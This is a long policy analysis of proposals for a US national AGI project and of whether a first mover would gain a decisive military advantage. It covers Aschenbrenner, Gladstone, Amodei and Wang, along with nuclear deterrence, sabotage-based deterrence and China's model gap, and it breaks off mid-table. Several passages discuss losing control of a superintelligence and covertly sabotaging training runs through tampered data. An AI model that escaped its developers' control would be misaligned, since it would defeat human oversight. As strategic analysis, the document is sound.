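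In 2026, the commissioners wanted independent security checks on Chinese open models in sensitive uses, according to a Chinese-language summary, Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). They also wanted companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales would not take manufacturing capacity the United States needed. Like the DX rating, this certification would put American needs ahead of other customers, but it would not require the government to build anything. None of the proposals in the summary is a national AGI project.

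## What do AI-lab insiders argue when they say the United States must win?

In June 2024, five months before the US-China commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the government would have one under way by 2027 or 2028. Over the next ten months, other people close to the AI labs also argued that America had to win. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wanted a coalition of democracies to gain military superiority through AI. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sold training data to several leading labs, told President Trump that America must win the "AI war". Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, who don't work at a lab, interviewed people who do and worked out how a state superintelligence project might succeed.

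All of them want the United States to stay ahead of China, but only Aschenbrenner and the Harrises describe a state project as the way to do it.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a lead

*Situational Awareness* argues that once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, the leading developer could run a hundred million of them, which might make a decade of AI progress in a year. Aschenbrenner expects this to produce superintelligence, which could then work on weapons. Billions of automated scientists and engineers might make a century of military progress in less than ten years. At that pace, an army that started with horses and trenches would have tanks within a couple of years, nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and stealth aircraft soon after that.

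Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the US-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner reasons that if superintelligence compresses decades of military research into a few years, a lead of one to three years in AI could be as decisive as the coalition's. He thinks it could even overcome nuclear deterrence, because better sensors might find submarines and tiny drones might sabotage missiles. The argument depends on how quickly a lead in AI turns into working weapons, and he admits that unknown frictions could slow this down.

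In 2024 he rated Chinese models as comparable, at best, to those of second-tier US labs, but he thought China could catch up by building faster and stealing American technology. Chinese factories could already make chips with perhaps a third to a half of the performance of Nvidia's for the same money. Chips are only part of the cost of a data center, so he expected China to be able to absorb the difference. In the previous decade China had also added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. American labs had better algorithms, but he thought their security was so poor that Chinese spies could steal the algorithms or copy a finished model.

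Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what China's leaders intend, and he worries more about what any dictator could do with superintelligence. He argues that coups and uprisings have always threatened dictators, but an obedient robot police force would end both threats, so a regime that had one might never fall. He prefers democracy partly because he doesn't claim to know the right values, and a free society can correct its mistakes. He therefore has a reason to want democracies ahead even if China doesn't plan to attack anyone.

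He also argues that a lead would make AI safer. With a two-year lead, the United States could pause for six months at a critical moment, or move much of its computing power to research on controlling its models, but with a two-month lead it would almost certainly race ahead. He doubts that a treaty could provide the same time. The United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads when they cut their arsenals, so neither could have gained much by cheating, but if a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country could win by cheating.

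A lead only helps with safety if its holder is willing to give some of it up, though. Aschenbrenner imagines the project's leaders looking at ambiguous safety measurements and wondering whether to delay the next training run by three months, when a report arrives that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He wants a serious chain of command to make that decision, but he doesn't say what evidence should lead it to choose the delay.

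### The government project he predicts

In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that "my main claim here is descriptive". He thinks the government will take charge of superintelligence whether or not anyone approves. He compares the change to spring 2020, when Congress went from ignoring Covid to spending more than 10% of GDP on it within weeks. Work on the atomic bomb also started slowly. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for his first $6,000 of government money, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects alarming demonstrations, such as an AI that helps novices make bioweapons, to prompt a similar shift in Washington.

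Aschenbrenner doesn't expect the army to employ the researchers, although he allows that it might. He thinks it more likely that the labs would "voluntarily" merge and work with the Department of Defense much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He points out that this is an unusually large role for private companies, since no company may possess a finished nuclear weapon. This arrangement is closest to the consortium among the forms that the forecasting workshop considered.

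He also argues that the government should be in charge because startups can't keep out Chinese spies and competition could push them to neglect safety. He thinks superintelligence will at first be the most powerful weapon in existence, and that democracies don't let chief executives command weapons of that kind. He recommends the project as well as predicting it, calling it the only sane option and saying that if it is inevitable, it should start early. His essay may have made the project more likely, since *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) credits it with bringing the idea into the mainstream.

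OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, after he wrote an internal memo criticizing its security. He later founded an investment firm focused on AGI. His dispute with OpenAI over security and his financial stake in AI growing as fast as he predicts don't make him wrong, but they are relevant when he describes the labs as careless or the growth as unstoppable.

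### What Aschenbrenner's project would make

Aschenbrenner writes that the project would be "integrally a defense project". He expects superintelligence to make the whole US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, so the United States would need to replace its armed forces rather than modernize them. But he wants the project to work first on defenses against superhuman hackers, engineered diseases, rogue superintelligence, and stealthy drones that could destroy US nuclear forces in a first strike.

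This work would be hard to keep purely defensive. In the same period, Aschenbrenner wants the project to stop Russia, North Korea and Iran from using superintelligence to develop weapons, and to shut down dangerous systems that other people have built. The targets would probably regard some of this as an attack. In a footnote, he lists impenetrable missile defense alongside drone swarms as advances that could leave rivals permanently behind. The prospect of either, even the defensive one, would tempt rivals to strike before the United States had it.

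Military uses would stay with the government permanently. Companies would develop civilian products later, "once the initial peril has passed". One of his precedents is nuclear power. The government harnessed the chain reaction first and kept the weapons for itself, but private nuclear energy flourished in the 1960s and 1970s. Another is Boeing, which built the B-29, B-47 and B-52 bombers with the military and then used that technology in the 707, the airliner that began the jet age. Boeing can still sell stealth fighters only to the government, but it sells civilian jets to anyone.

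These examples are good evidence that a military project can lead to useful civilian products, but weaker evidence of when it would. Boeing sold the 707 in the middle of the Cold War, which suggests that civilian uses can begin before the world is stable. Aschenbrenner's project would delay them until the danger had passed, and he gives no test for deciding when it has.

In his plan, close allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would join the project, as Britain joined the American atomic bomb effort under the secret Quebec Agreement. A wider group of countries would get the peaceful benefits if they gave up superintelligence projects of their own. China would receive an offer only once it was clear that the United States would win. It would get a share of the benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs if it accepted limits on the technology and rules on safety.

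China would have a strong reason to sabotage the project before the United States offered the deal. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would respond to any state's aggressive bid for dominance with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centers. Aschenbrenner wants the deal partly to prevent a last-ditch attack, but by the time the United States offered it, China would have no way to hold the United States to its promise.

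### Gladstone's plan for a state project

The Harrises spent a year on their report and interviewed more than 100 people, including lab researchers and executives, intelligence professionals, special forces operators and constitutional lawyers. They believe that superintelligence could give the United States a "decisive – possibly permanent – advantage". Like Aschenbrenner, they think poor security could waste that advantage, but they go further and argue that the United States has no real lead until it secures its labs. American intelligence agencies can't freely spy on American companies, but Chinese agencies can, so a breakthrough in California might reach China's military before it reached America's.

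The Harrises worry about sabotage as much as theft. They toured an AI data center with former special forces operators, one of whom thought an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The center's head of security estimated that it would take at least six months to get the $2 billion site running again. The Harrises point out that even a perfectly guarded model is of little use if its owner has to move the work to a less secure building.

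In the Harrises' plan, the United States would try to delay China's progress, secure its own AI research, and only then pursue superintelligence. The Department of Energy would probably oversee the project, with support from DARPA, the National Security Agency, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command. AI companies would do most of the technical work, because most of the specialists the Harrises asked thought the government would run it badly. Investors would share the profits from any models that were safe to sell, while the government would pay for security, control and oversight.

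The Harrises say the project must include "active, offensive operations right from the beginning", because defenses alone can't keep out a determined state. Whenever researchers developed something that could buy the United States time, operators would use it against Chinese AI projects, and what they learned would influence what the researchers built next. The Harrises redacted the details of many of the tools they have in mind. A former cyber intelligence operator told them that superintelligence will "be a weapon for all intents and purposes". Civilian uses would reach the open market through an economic "offramp" from the secure project, but the Harrises leave its design to whoever sets the project up.

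The Harrises say more than Aschenbrenner about when to stop. They think the project's overseers should be able to halt development after a serious security breach, or if technical evidence suggests that people couldn't control a superintelligence. They would rather build narrow tools than a general system until researchers have solved the control problem. They also hope that better intelligence on China would give the United States the option of not building superintelligence at all.

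Most of the interviewees are anonymous, so readers can't check how the Harrises chose them. No national security professional they spoke to took cooperation with China seriously. That is useful evidence about opinion in the profession, but people who have spent their careers on offensive operations are more likely than most to recommend them. Gladstone also has an interest, because a government that took its advice might well hire it. The firm specializes in AI and national security, and in the report it offers further recommendations on request.

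### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei starts from a similar fear of dictatorship but does not ask for a state project. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he wrote that he saw no strong reason to think AI would favor democracy. He argued that it makes propaganda and surveillance easier, so people who want a free world will have to fight for one. He proposed an "entente strategy", a name taken from a forthcoming RAND paper, in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly, and delay its rivals by restricting their access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

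The coalition would then use AI to achieve "robust military superiority (the stick)" and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its strategy (the carrot). As more countries joined, its remaining adversaries would grow isolated, until they too were better off giving up the contest and taking the benefits. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

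Amodei and Aschenbrenner both model their offers on Atoms for Peace, the 1950s program through which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology. But Aschenbrenner's project would delay civilian products until the danger had passed, and Amodei's coalition would need them early to win supporters. Most of Amodei's essay is about medicine, poverty and work. Under his plan, the companies would stay private and cooperate closely with democratic governments.

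In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark replied that the strategy was fundamentally flawed and would harm US national security, regardless of one's ethical preferences.

Amodei has since said more about the risk from democracies themselves, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He still wanted to arm them and to stop selling chips to China, but he ranked democracies with advanced AI second only to the Chinese Communist Party on his list of worries. AI tools need few people to run them, so a handful of officials might control a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He would allow AI for national defense except where it would make a democracy "more like our autocratic adversaries". This exception rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and calls for great caution with autonomous weapons. Anthropic later fell out with the Department of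 Defense over limits of this kind.

Amodei also warned that if one country's military had the equivalent of a nation of AI geniuses and no other country had anything similar, the others would be as helpless as mice at war with humans. He gave this as a reason to keep autocracies from getting such AI first, but a US military project would put every other country, including America's allies, in the same position. His coalition would spread control among several governments if its members really shared the technology.

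By June 2026, Anthropic was calling for binding audits of the most advanced models. Alongside this proposal, Dario Amodei published an essay that portrayed AI as a strategic weapon of nation-states, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

Amodei's policies would also help his company. Anthropic sells AI to defense and intelligence agencies, and The Decoder reported that critics have pointed to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with the data company Palantir. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors. But Amodei also lists AI companies among the threats, and admits that this is awkward for the head of one to say.

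### Wang's "AI war"

Wang used the most warlike language but made the least radical proposals. On January 21, 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, he ran a full-page ad in The Washington Post with the words "America must win the AI war" (Albergotti 2025, *Scale AI CEO to Trump*). The letter behind it, Scale AI's *Win the AI War*, doesn't mention AGI. Wang asked for more spending on computing power and data, cheaper energy, rules that let an AI workforce grow, federal agencies ready to use AI by 2027, and a review of regulation.

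Wang's best argument is that a country can invent the strongest AI and still lose by failing to use it. In the letter, he said that China's government spends about ten times as much as the US government on deploying AI. *Statement by Alexandr Wang* (Wang, 2025), his testimony to a House committee that April, added that federal agencies had identified more than 1,700 uses for AI but made no meaningful progress with any of them. He called the race "neck-and-neck", with China ahead on data, the United States ahead on computing power, and the two tied on algorithms. He wanted a national reserve of government data and for every agency to start a major program using AI agents within a year.

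Military planning was one of the first uses of AI that Scale AI's Alexandr Wang named. The company had a contract for Thunderforge, a Department of Defense program that uses AI agents to plan operations. In CSIS's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the transcript of a public interview, Wang described the program as a step toward "agentic warfare", in which AI speeds up planning that people now do slowly by hand. He also wanted thorough testing before the military relied on such systems.

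Wang told Congress that whichever country wins on data will almost certainly win the AI race. His company, Scale, sells data and was valued at more than $14 billion. In his letter, he urged the government to follow the big technology companies, which he said put about 30% of their AI investment into data, and some of that government spending could have gone to Scale. But he seems to have believed in the military work. He grew up in Los Alamos, where his parents were physicists at the nuclear weapons laboratory, and he took defense contracts even though his investors were skeptical and some employees quit over it.

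The first heading of the plan in his testimony was "Dominate". A month earlier he had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warned that a bid for unilateral dominance would provoke sabotage. The two positions are compatible if "dominate" means selling more AI and using it better, which is mostly what he proposed. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that states strengthen their economies and armed forces with AI. The word is still an odd choice, because he had just explained why rivals would find dominance threatening.

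### The four cases compared

| Author | Who would build it | Main reason to win | First uses named | Civilian uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness* | Merged labs under government direction | A decisive military advantage, and time for safety | Defense against hackers, drones, bioweapons and rogue AI | Private products after the danger passes |
| Harris and Harris | Companies in a partnership, probably overseen by the Department of Energy | A lasting lead that China can't steal | Operations to delay and disrupt rival AI projects | An "offramp" to the market, not yet designed |
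| Amodei | Private companies in a coalition of democracies | To keep autocracies from setting the terms | Military superiority, alongside shared benefits | Early, partly to win countries over |
| Wang | Private companies, with government as customer and data supplier | To beat China at using AI | Military planning and agency work | At the same time as military uses |

The authors who want a state project put civilian uses last. They think superintelligence could arrive suddenly and settle the contest within months, so anything that doesn't help with survival has to wait. Wang, by contrast, expects a long contest over who uses AI best, in which its use in hospitals and tax offices counts too.

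### Which forecasts have held?

Aschenbrenner gave the most dates, and his technical forecasts have been more accurate than his political ones. He expected AI to beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026, and it has. He expected AI agents to start automating software engineering widely by 2027 or 2028, and this is already happening. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was producing most of the code at major AI companies by June 2026.

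The lab employees who spoke to the Harrises were a little too optimistic. In early 2025, some said that AI already wrote as much as half of their lab's code, and they expected it to write 75% by the end of the year. They were right that the share would grow, but many also thought that agents able to do most software engineering work were less than a year away. In January 2026, Amodei still described an AI that could do an engineer's whole job as something that might come soon.

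Aschenbrenner forecast that China could get enough computing power within a few years. That has not happened so far, and the US-China commission still reported a large gap in November 2026. He also warned in 2024 that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months unless they improved their security. That period has passed, but a successful theft might never become public.

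He expected Washington to start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether it needed an AGI Manhattan Project, and he expected the project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. The US-China commission had already recommended one in 2024, but Congress did nothing. By early December 2026 the government had not merged the labs or moved any researchers to a secure site, though his forecast runs through the end of 2028.

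## Would the first country to build AGI gain a decisive military advantage?

Aschenbrenner and the Harrises expect superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive advantage. Jim Mitre of RAND was more cautious in March 2025, when he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI "might enable a significant first-mover advantage" through the sudden emergence of a "decisive wonder weapon", according to The Washington Times (2025). Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* describes candidates for such a weapon, including a cyberattack that completely disarms an enemy and sensors that locate its nuclear weapons.

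The argument has five premises:

1. AGI makes weapons research much faster.
2. The leader can test, build and field the results quickly.
3. The lead lasts long enough to use.
4. Rivals neither steal the system nor attack before it is ready.
5. The leader stays in control of what it built.

The advantage is decisive only if all five premises hold. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. In practice the premises affect one another. For example, very fast research would lengthen the lead but leave less time to learn how to control the system.

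### From a lead in AI to a lead in weapons

An illustrative calculation shows how much depends on the numbers:

effective lead = calendar lead × research speedup

With a two-year lead and a tenfold speedup, the leader does 20 years' worth of research before its rival has AGI. That is close to the technological gap of 20 to 30 years that Aschenbrenner sees between the US-led coalition and Iraq in 1991. With a three-month lead and the same speedup, the leader does only 2.5 years' worth.

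A common guess is that AI could speed up research tenfold. Hendrycks and colleagues use that figure as a modest estimate for AI research itself. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. In that case, before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first went on patrol, submarine detection would be 50 years past where planners expected it to be when that submarine retired. They present this as a thought experiment and say nobody has a sound way to project AI's effect on science.

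The need for experiments limits how much AGI could speed up weapons development. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Govind Pimpale, an AI policy researcher, notes that even an infinitely capable AI would have to wait for people to run experiments. If experiments that AI can't speed up take 20% of a weapons program's time, AI can make the program at most five times faster. A two-year lead in AGI would then be worth at most 10 years of weapons development at the original pace.

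The leader also needs time to test and build what it designs, so any weapon in service when the rival gets AGI must come from research that finished earlier. That time should be subtracted from the calendar lead before multiplying the lead by any speedup in research.

| Calendar lead | Research lead at tenfold speed | Lead in fielded weapons if testing and production take one year | If they take 18 months |
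|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 20 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| Three months | 2.5 years | None | None |

These figures slightly overstate the leader's advantage, because the rival makes ordinary progress in the meantime. They also describe a single day. If the leader stayed two years ahead, it would later field more of its research, but by then the rival would have its own AGI to design countermeasures.

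Pimpale thinks an AI lead could be decisive, but he expects that turning a sufficient lead into the ability to disarm a nuclear rival would take two to five years. On that estimate, a two-year lead would be running out just as the first new forces entered service.

Armed forces also take time to change how they fight. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied how general-purpose technologies such as electricity have transformed them. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that this history suggests a country is unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance. On this view, strength still depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, made a similar point to Pruet and colleagues, comparing a military that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

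The precedent is weaker for AGI than for earlier technologies because electricity, unlike AGI, couldn't redesign factories or train workers. But generals would still have to trust the new weapons, and someone would have to build them. Burdette's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a January 2026 RAND report, advises the US military to use AI for mass, deception, cyber resilience and giving junior commanders more freedom to act, none of which is a single decisive weapon.

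### Would the lead last?

People who favor racing to build AGI seem to imagine a level of AI that beats anything weaker. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the size of the gap between countries may matter more. For example, a country whose AI is at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

The leading AI developer might not get far ahead of its rivals. If extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, catching up is easier than pushing ahead. A company that is behind can also train its model on a better model's answers. But if each AI system finds more efficient ways to train the next, a small lead could grow quickly. It is unclear which of these effects would be stronger.

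Theft could end the lead much faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of security, where the top level can keep out a determined state. They doubt that any company could reach level four or five within a few months. A rival that stole the finished model would reduce the time lead to almost nothing, although the leader would keep any weapons it had already built.

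### Could it defeat nuclear deterrence?

Unlike Iraq in 1991, China and Russia have nuclear weapons, so Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its rivals but leave nuclear deterrence intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance. Only a strategic monopoly would give a state a decisive advantage over a nuclear power.

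Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. An attacker could prevent retaliation by destroying all of its rival's weapons, disabling the networks that carry launch orders, or shooting down the missiles launched in reply. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said they expect AI to help with each of these, but probably not enough to prevent retaliation.

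Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. They are quiet, they hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and radar barely penetrates seawater. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that look for wakes. The defender could respond with decoys as simple as an underwater loudspeaker playing a recording of a submarine. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would need to destroy every one. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker's chance of destroying all ten is only about 60%.

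China and Russia also put missiles on trucks. AI is better suited to finding these, because it can search huge numbers of satellite images and learn from military parades what the launchers look like. But the defender can hang netting over roads, build dummy trucks or drive faster, none of which requires advanced AI.

US missile defense is currently very limited. Pimpale counts 44 US interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target, so if each were fired at a different missile, they would stop about 24. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defense would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear bomb, such as the nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing.

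Cutting off a country's leaders from their nuclear forces might not prevent retaliation. Britain's nuclear-armed submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to launch if Britain has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system meant to retaliate automatically if its leadership was gone.

The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND, that a disarming strike is a one-off event with an enormous number of parts that must all go right, and that nobody can rehearse it. AGI could improve simulations of the strike, but the attacker would have no good way to tell whether they were right. The defender's weapons can be very simple. LawAI points out that nuclear warheads and their missiles can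 run on technology familiar in the 1950s.

Pimpale (2026), however, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that cost has protected nuclear deterrence more than physics has. If AI did most of the engineering, the leader could afford satellites that scan the oceans, underwater drones that follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, cutting the expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands and perhaps making leaders more willing to attack. He also notes that China and Russia keep their mobile launchers in known garrisons in peacetime, so a surprise attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea.

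Pimpale's figures don't fully support the conclusion. In his example, stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, and AI then cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, a hundredfold drop. But he forecasts a tenfold drop, which would only make the interceptor cost the same as the missile. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and overheads account for between half and about 70% of spending, so costs would fall only by a factor of two or three if AI did all that work for free. A tenfold saving would need AI to remove most of the cost of production as well. Pimpale thinks it could, because engineering and testing make up most of the price of many parts. For example, a device that helps a satellite find its bearings can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware.

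The speed of AI progress is a bigger problem for defenders of deterrence. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that if AI improved faster than states could adapt, a rival's forces might be vulnerable for a time. Some improvements could also go undetected. China would notice 100,000 new interceptors but might not notice that the United States had become much better at analyzing existing satellite images.

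Even then, a president would have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons based on an AI system's assessment that it had found every target. The United States had a nuclear monopoly in the late 1940s and did not use it to attack the Soviet Union. Strategists also disagree about how much of an enemy's arsenal a strike would have to destroy to be worthwhile. Many academics think destroying 90% is close to useless, because the remaining 10% would still be devastating. US policy has long been based on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A president who accepted that view might act on a weaker advantage than the academics expect.

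### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premises of the race but argue that racing would still be a mistake. They assume that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive advantage. This requires a way around nuclear retaliation and a sudden leap in capability, because they say rivals could keep up with gradual progress. They also assume that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care most about survival. They argue that three dangers follow from these assumptions.

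The first risk is war. If an American project could end China's ability to retaliate, China would have good reason to attack before the project finished. China might not attack if it didn't understand the stakes, but then it wouldn't be racing either. The United States could try to hide the project, but data centers and power plants are hard to hide. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for either country to slow down for safety. Better security could protect the American lead by keeping Chinese spies from copying the model, but it would also give China more reason to use force.

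The country could also lose control of its AGI. An AI that could outpace every rival would have to improve extremely quickly, leaving the least time to work out how to control it. If it could defeat any army, it could also defeat the army of the country that built it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if racing doubles the pace of development, safety researchers get half as long to work with each generation of models. Governments might accept this danger. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would tolerate a risk above 10%. By comparison, they write, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million before the first atomic test.

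The last danger is that the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans that the United States would have over China. Winning the race could therefore end American democracy, which it was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with these payoffs, shown here for one of the two states:

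| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better whenever p is more than one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement. The threshold depends on the numbers they chose, but it will be low whenever mutual restraint is much better than every other outcome.

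*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different model, in which restraint fails. In a nuclear standoff, let V be the value of winning, D the damage if a first strike fails, I the cost of trying, and π the chance of success. Striking is worthwhile only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D) / π. If D is 100 and I is 1, V must exceed 910 when the chance of success is 10%, but only about 12 when it is 90%. Reliable retaliation keeps the chance of success low, so waiting is the better choice. In the AGI race, the paper argues, the loser can't retaliate, and waiting doesn't reduce the risk of a global catastrophe because the other side builds AGI anyway.

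The two models differ over whether holding back changes what the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it does, because a country that races persuades its rival that racing is necessary. In their payoff table, a state gets 3 whether it races or holds back, as long as its rival holds back. If the rival races, the state gets 1 for racing and 0 for holding back. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but with these payoffs racing is never worse than holding back and is sometimes better. Cooperation or deterrence is needed to make holding back the better choice, and they propose both.

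Katzke and Futerman's case for restraint therefore depends on each side's ability to check on the other. They think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centers that satellites can see. They admit that checking would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with much less computing power.

### Deterrence by sabotage

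Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals could restrain one another without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. No power would try to gain a strategic monopoly, because each would know that the others would disable its project.

An attacker would start with espionage and then move to covert sabotage. Insiders could tamper with the training data, and hackers could quietly degrade a training run. Training is unpredictable even without interference, so the developer might not notice. If covert sabotage failed, the attacker could openly hack the cooling or power systems, and then bomb the data center. Building underground would protect against missiles, but it would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still sabotage the project.

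Hendrycks and colleagues believe this situation already exists, but they want governments to make it more stable. They suggest that governments agree on which actions count as escalation, build data centers away from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a facility that only runs consumer chatbots. They also want governments to agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972.

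Fearon's chapter in Kreps and colleagues argues that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, a country that comes second can still protect its vital interests, so neither an intense race nor a preemptive attack is worth the risk. That would make a threat to bomb American data centers hard to believe. But another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that leaders act on what they believe about AGI. A government that wrongly thinks it is about to lose its deterrent may attack anyway.

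Sabotage is also hard to time. Pruet and colleagues argue that when AI improves gradually, a country that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting. It has a strong reason to attack only if a sudden jump would give its rival a decisive advantage, but that is also when it would have the least warning. Pimpale adds that sabotage works only if it comes early, because destroying the leader's next training run won't take away a capable enough model it already has.

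It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues say a state should expect sabotage if any rival believes the state's AI project poses an unacceptable risk, which leaves the decision to whichever rival is most easily alarmed. Miles Brundage, also in the RAND collection, prefers threats tied to specific safety and security standards, so that a country knows how to avoid an attack. Nuclear powers took decades to develop procedures for managing this kind of danger, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that nothing equivalent exists for superhuman AI.

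Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack and keep working, which would reduce a rival's temptation to strike. This is the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. Their system of deterrence depends on every project staying vulnerable, so they would see such resilience as a step toward escaping it.

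### What AI hacking changes

AI's progress in hacking is the most relevant new evidence from 2026. In February, Pruet and colleagues cited cybersecurity as one narrow area where AI was improving especially fast. In June, Pimpale argued that the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find software vulnerabilities could help an attacker confuse or delay a country's early-warning systems, though he doubted that anyone could hack them outright.

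This strengthens the premises about fast research and fast fielding, at least for cyberweapons. Software doesn't need a factory, so fielding it takes very little time off the lead. In the earlier calculation, a three-month lead gave no advantage in fielded weapons, but for a cyberweapon, most of the 2.5-year advantage might remain.

The same skills make theft and sabotage easier, which weakens the assumption that rivals will do neither. A country doesn't need the world's best model to break into the company that has it. AI can also help the company defend itself, and it isn't clear whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

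An attack on nuclear command networks would still be hard to test. As Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, an attacker can't try its malware on the real network, because that could look like the start of a first strike. It would have to practice on a model of a system whose details are among its rival's best-kept secrets. Better hacking therefore helps much more with achieving subnuclear dominance than with a disarming strike, which requires finding every submarine. Power grids and ports are easier to study, and even a partial success against them does damage.

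## Is China racing to build AGI, and what follows if the claim is wrong?

Proposals for a national AGI project often merge three claims about China: that its companies' models are close behind American ones, that its military is adopting AI, and that its leaders are running a state project to reach AGI before the United States does. Any of these could be true without the others, but only the third would directly support an American crash program. Lovely's main criticism of the US-China commission was that its 2024 report had no evidence that China was racing to build AGI.

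### How close are China's models?

On December 3, 2026, the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best publicly available American models. Raschka (2026) calculated this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* from an index that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best downloadable American model, was 177 days behind.

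A gap in months measures time rather than ability. Raschka finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched an open model's score, then counts the days since. The count rises daily until someone releases a better open model. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind 29 days later, although the model hadn't changed. If the leading developers speed up, the gap in ability grows even if the gap in months stays the same.

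We also can't infer from the gap how soon China could overtake the United States. A company that is behind can copy known methods, but that may not help it once there is nobody left to copy. The comparison also covers only released models, so it would leave out a better model that a lab in either country had kept private.

Other estimates differ, mainly because they use different tests. *Open-weight models* lists several from Epoch AI, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives estimates for hacking from the British government's AI Security Institute.

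| Date | Source | Ability tested | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
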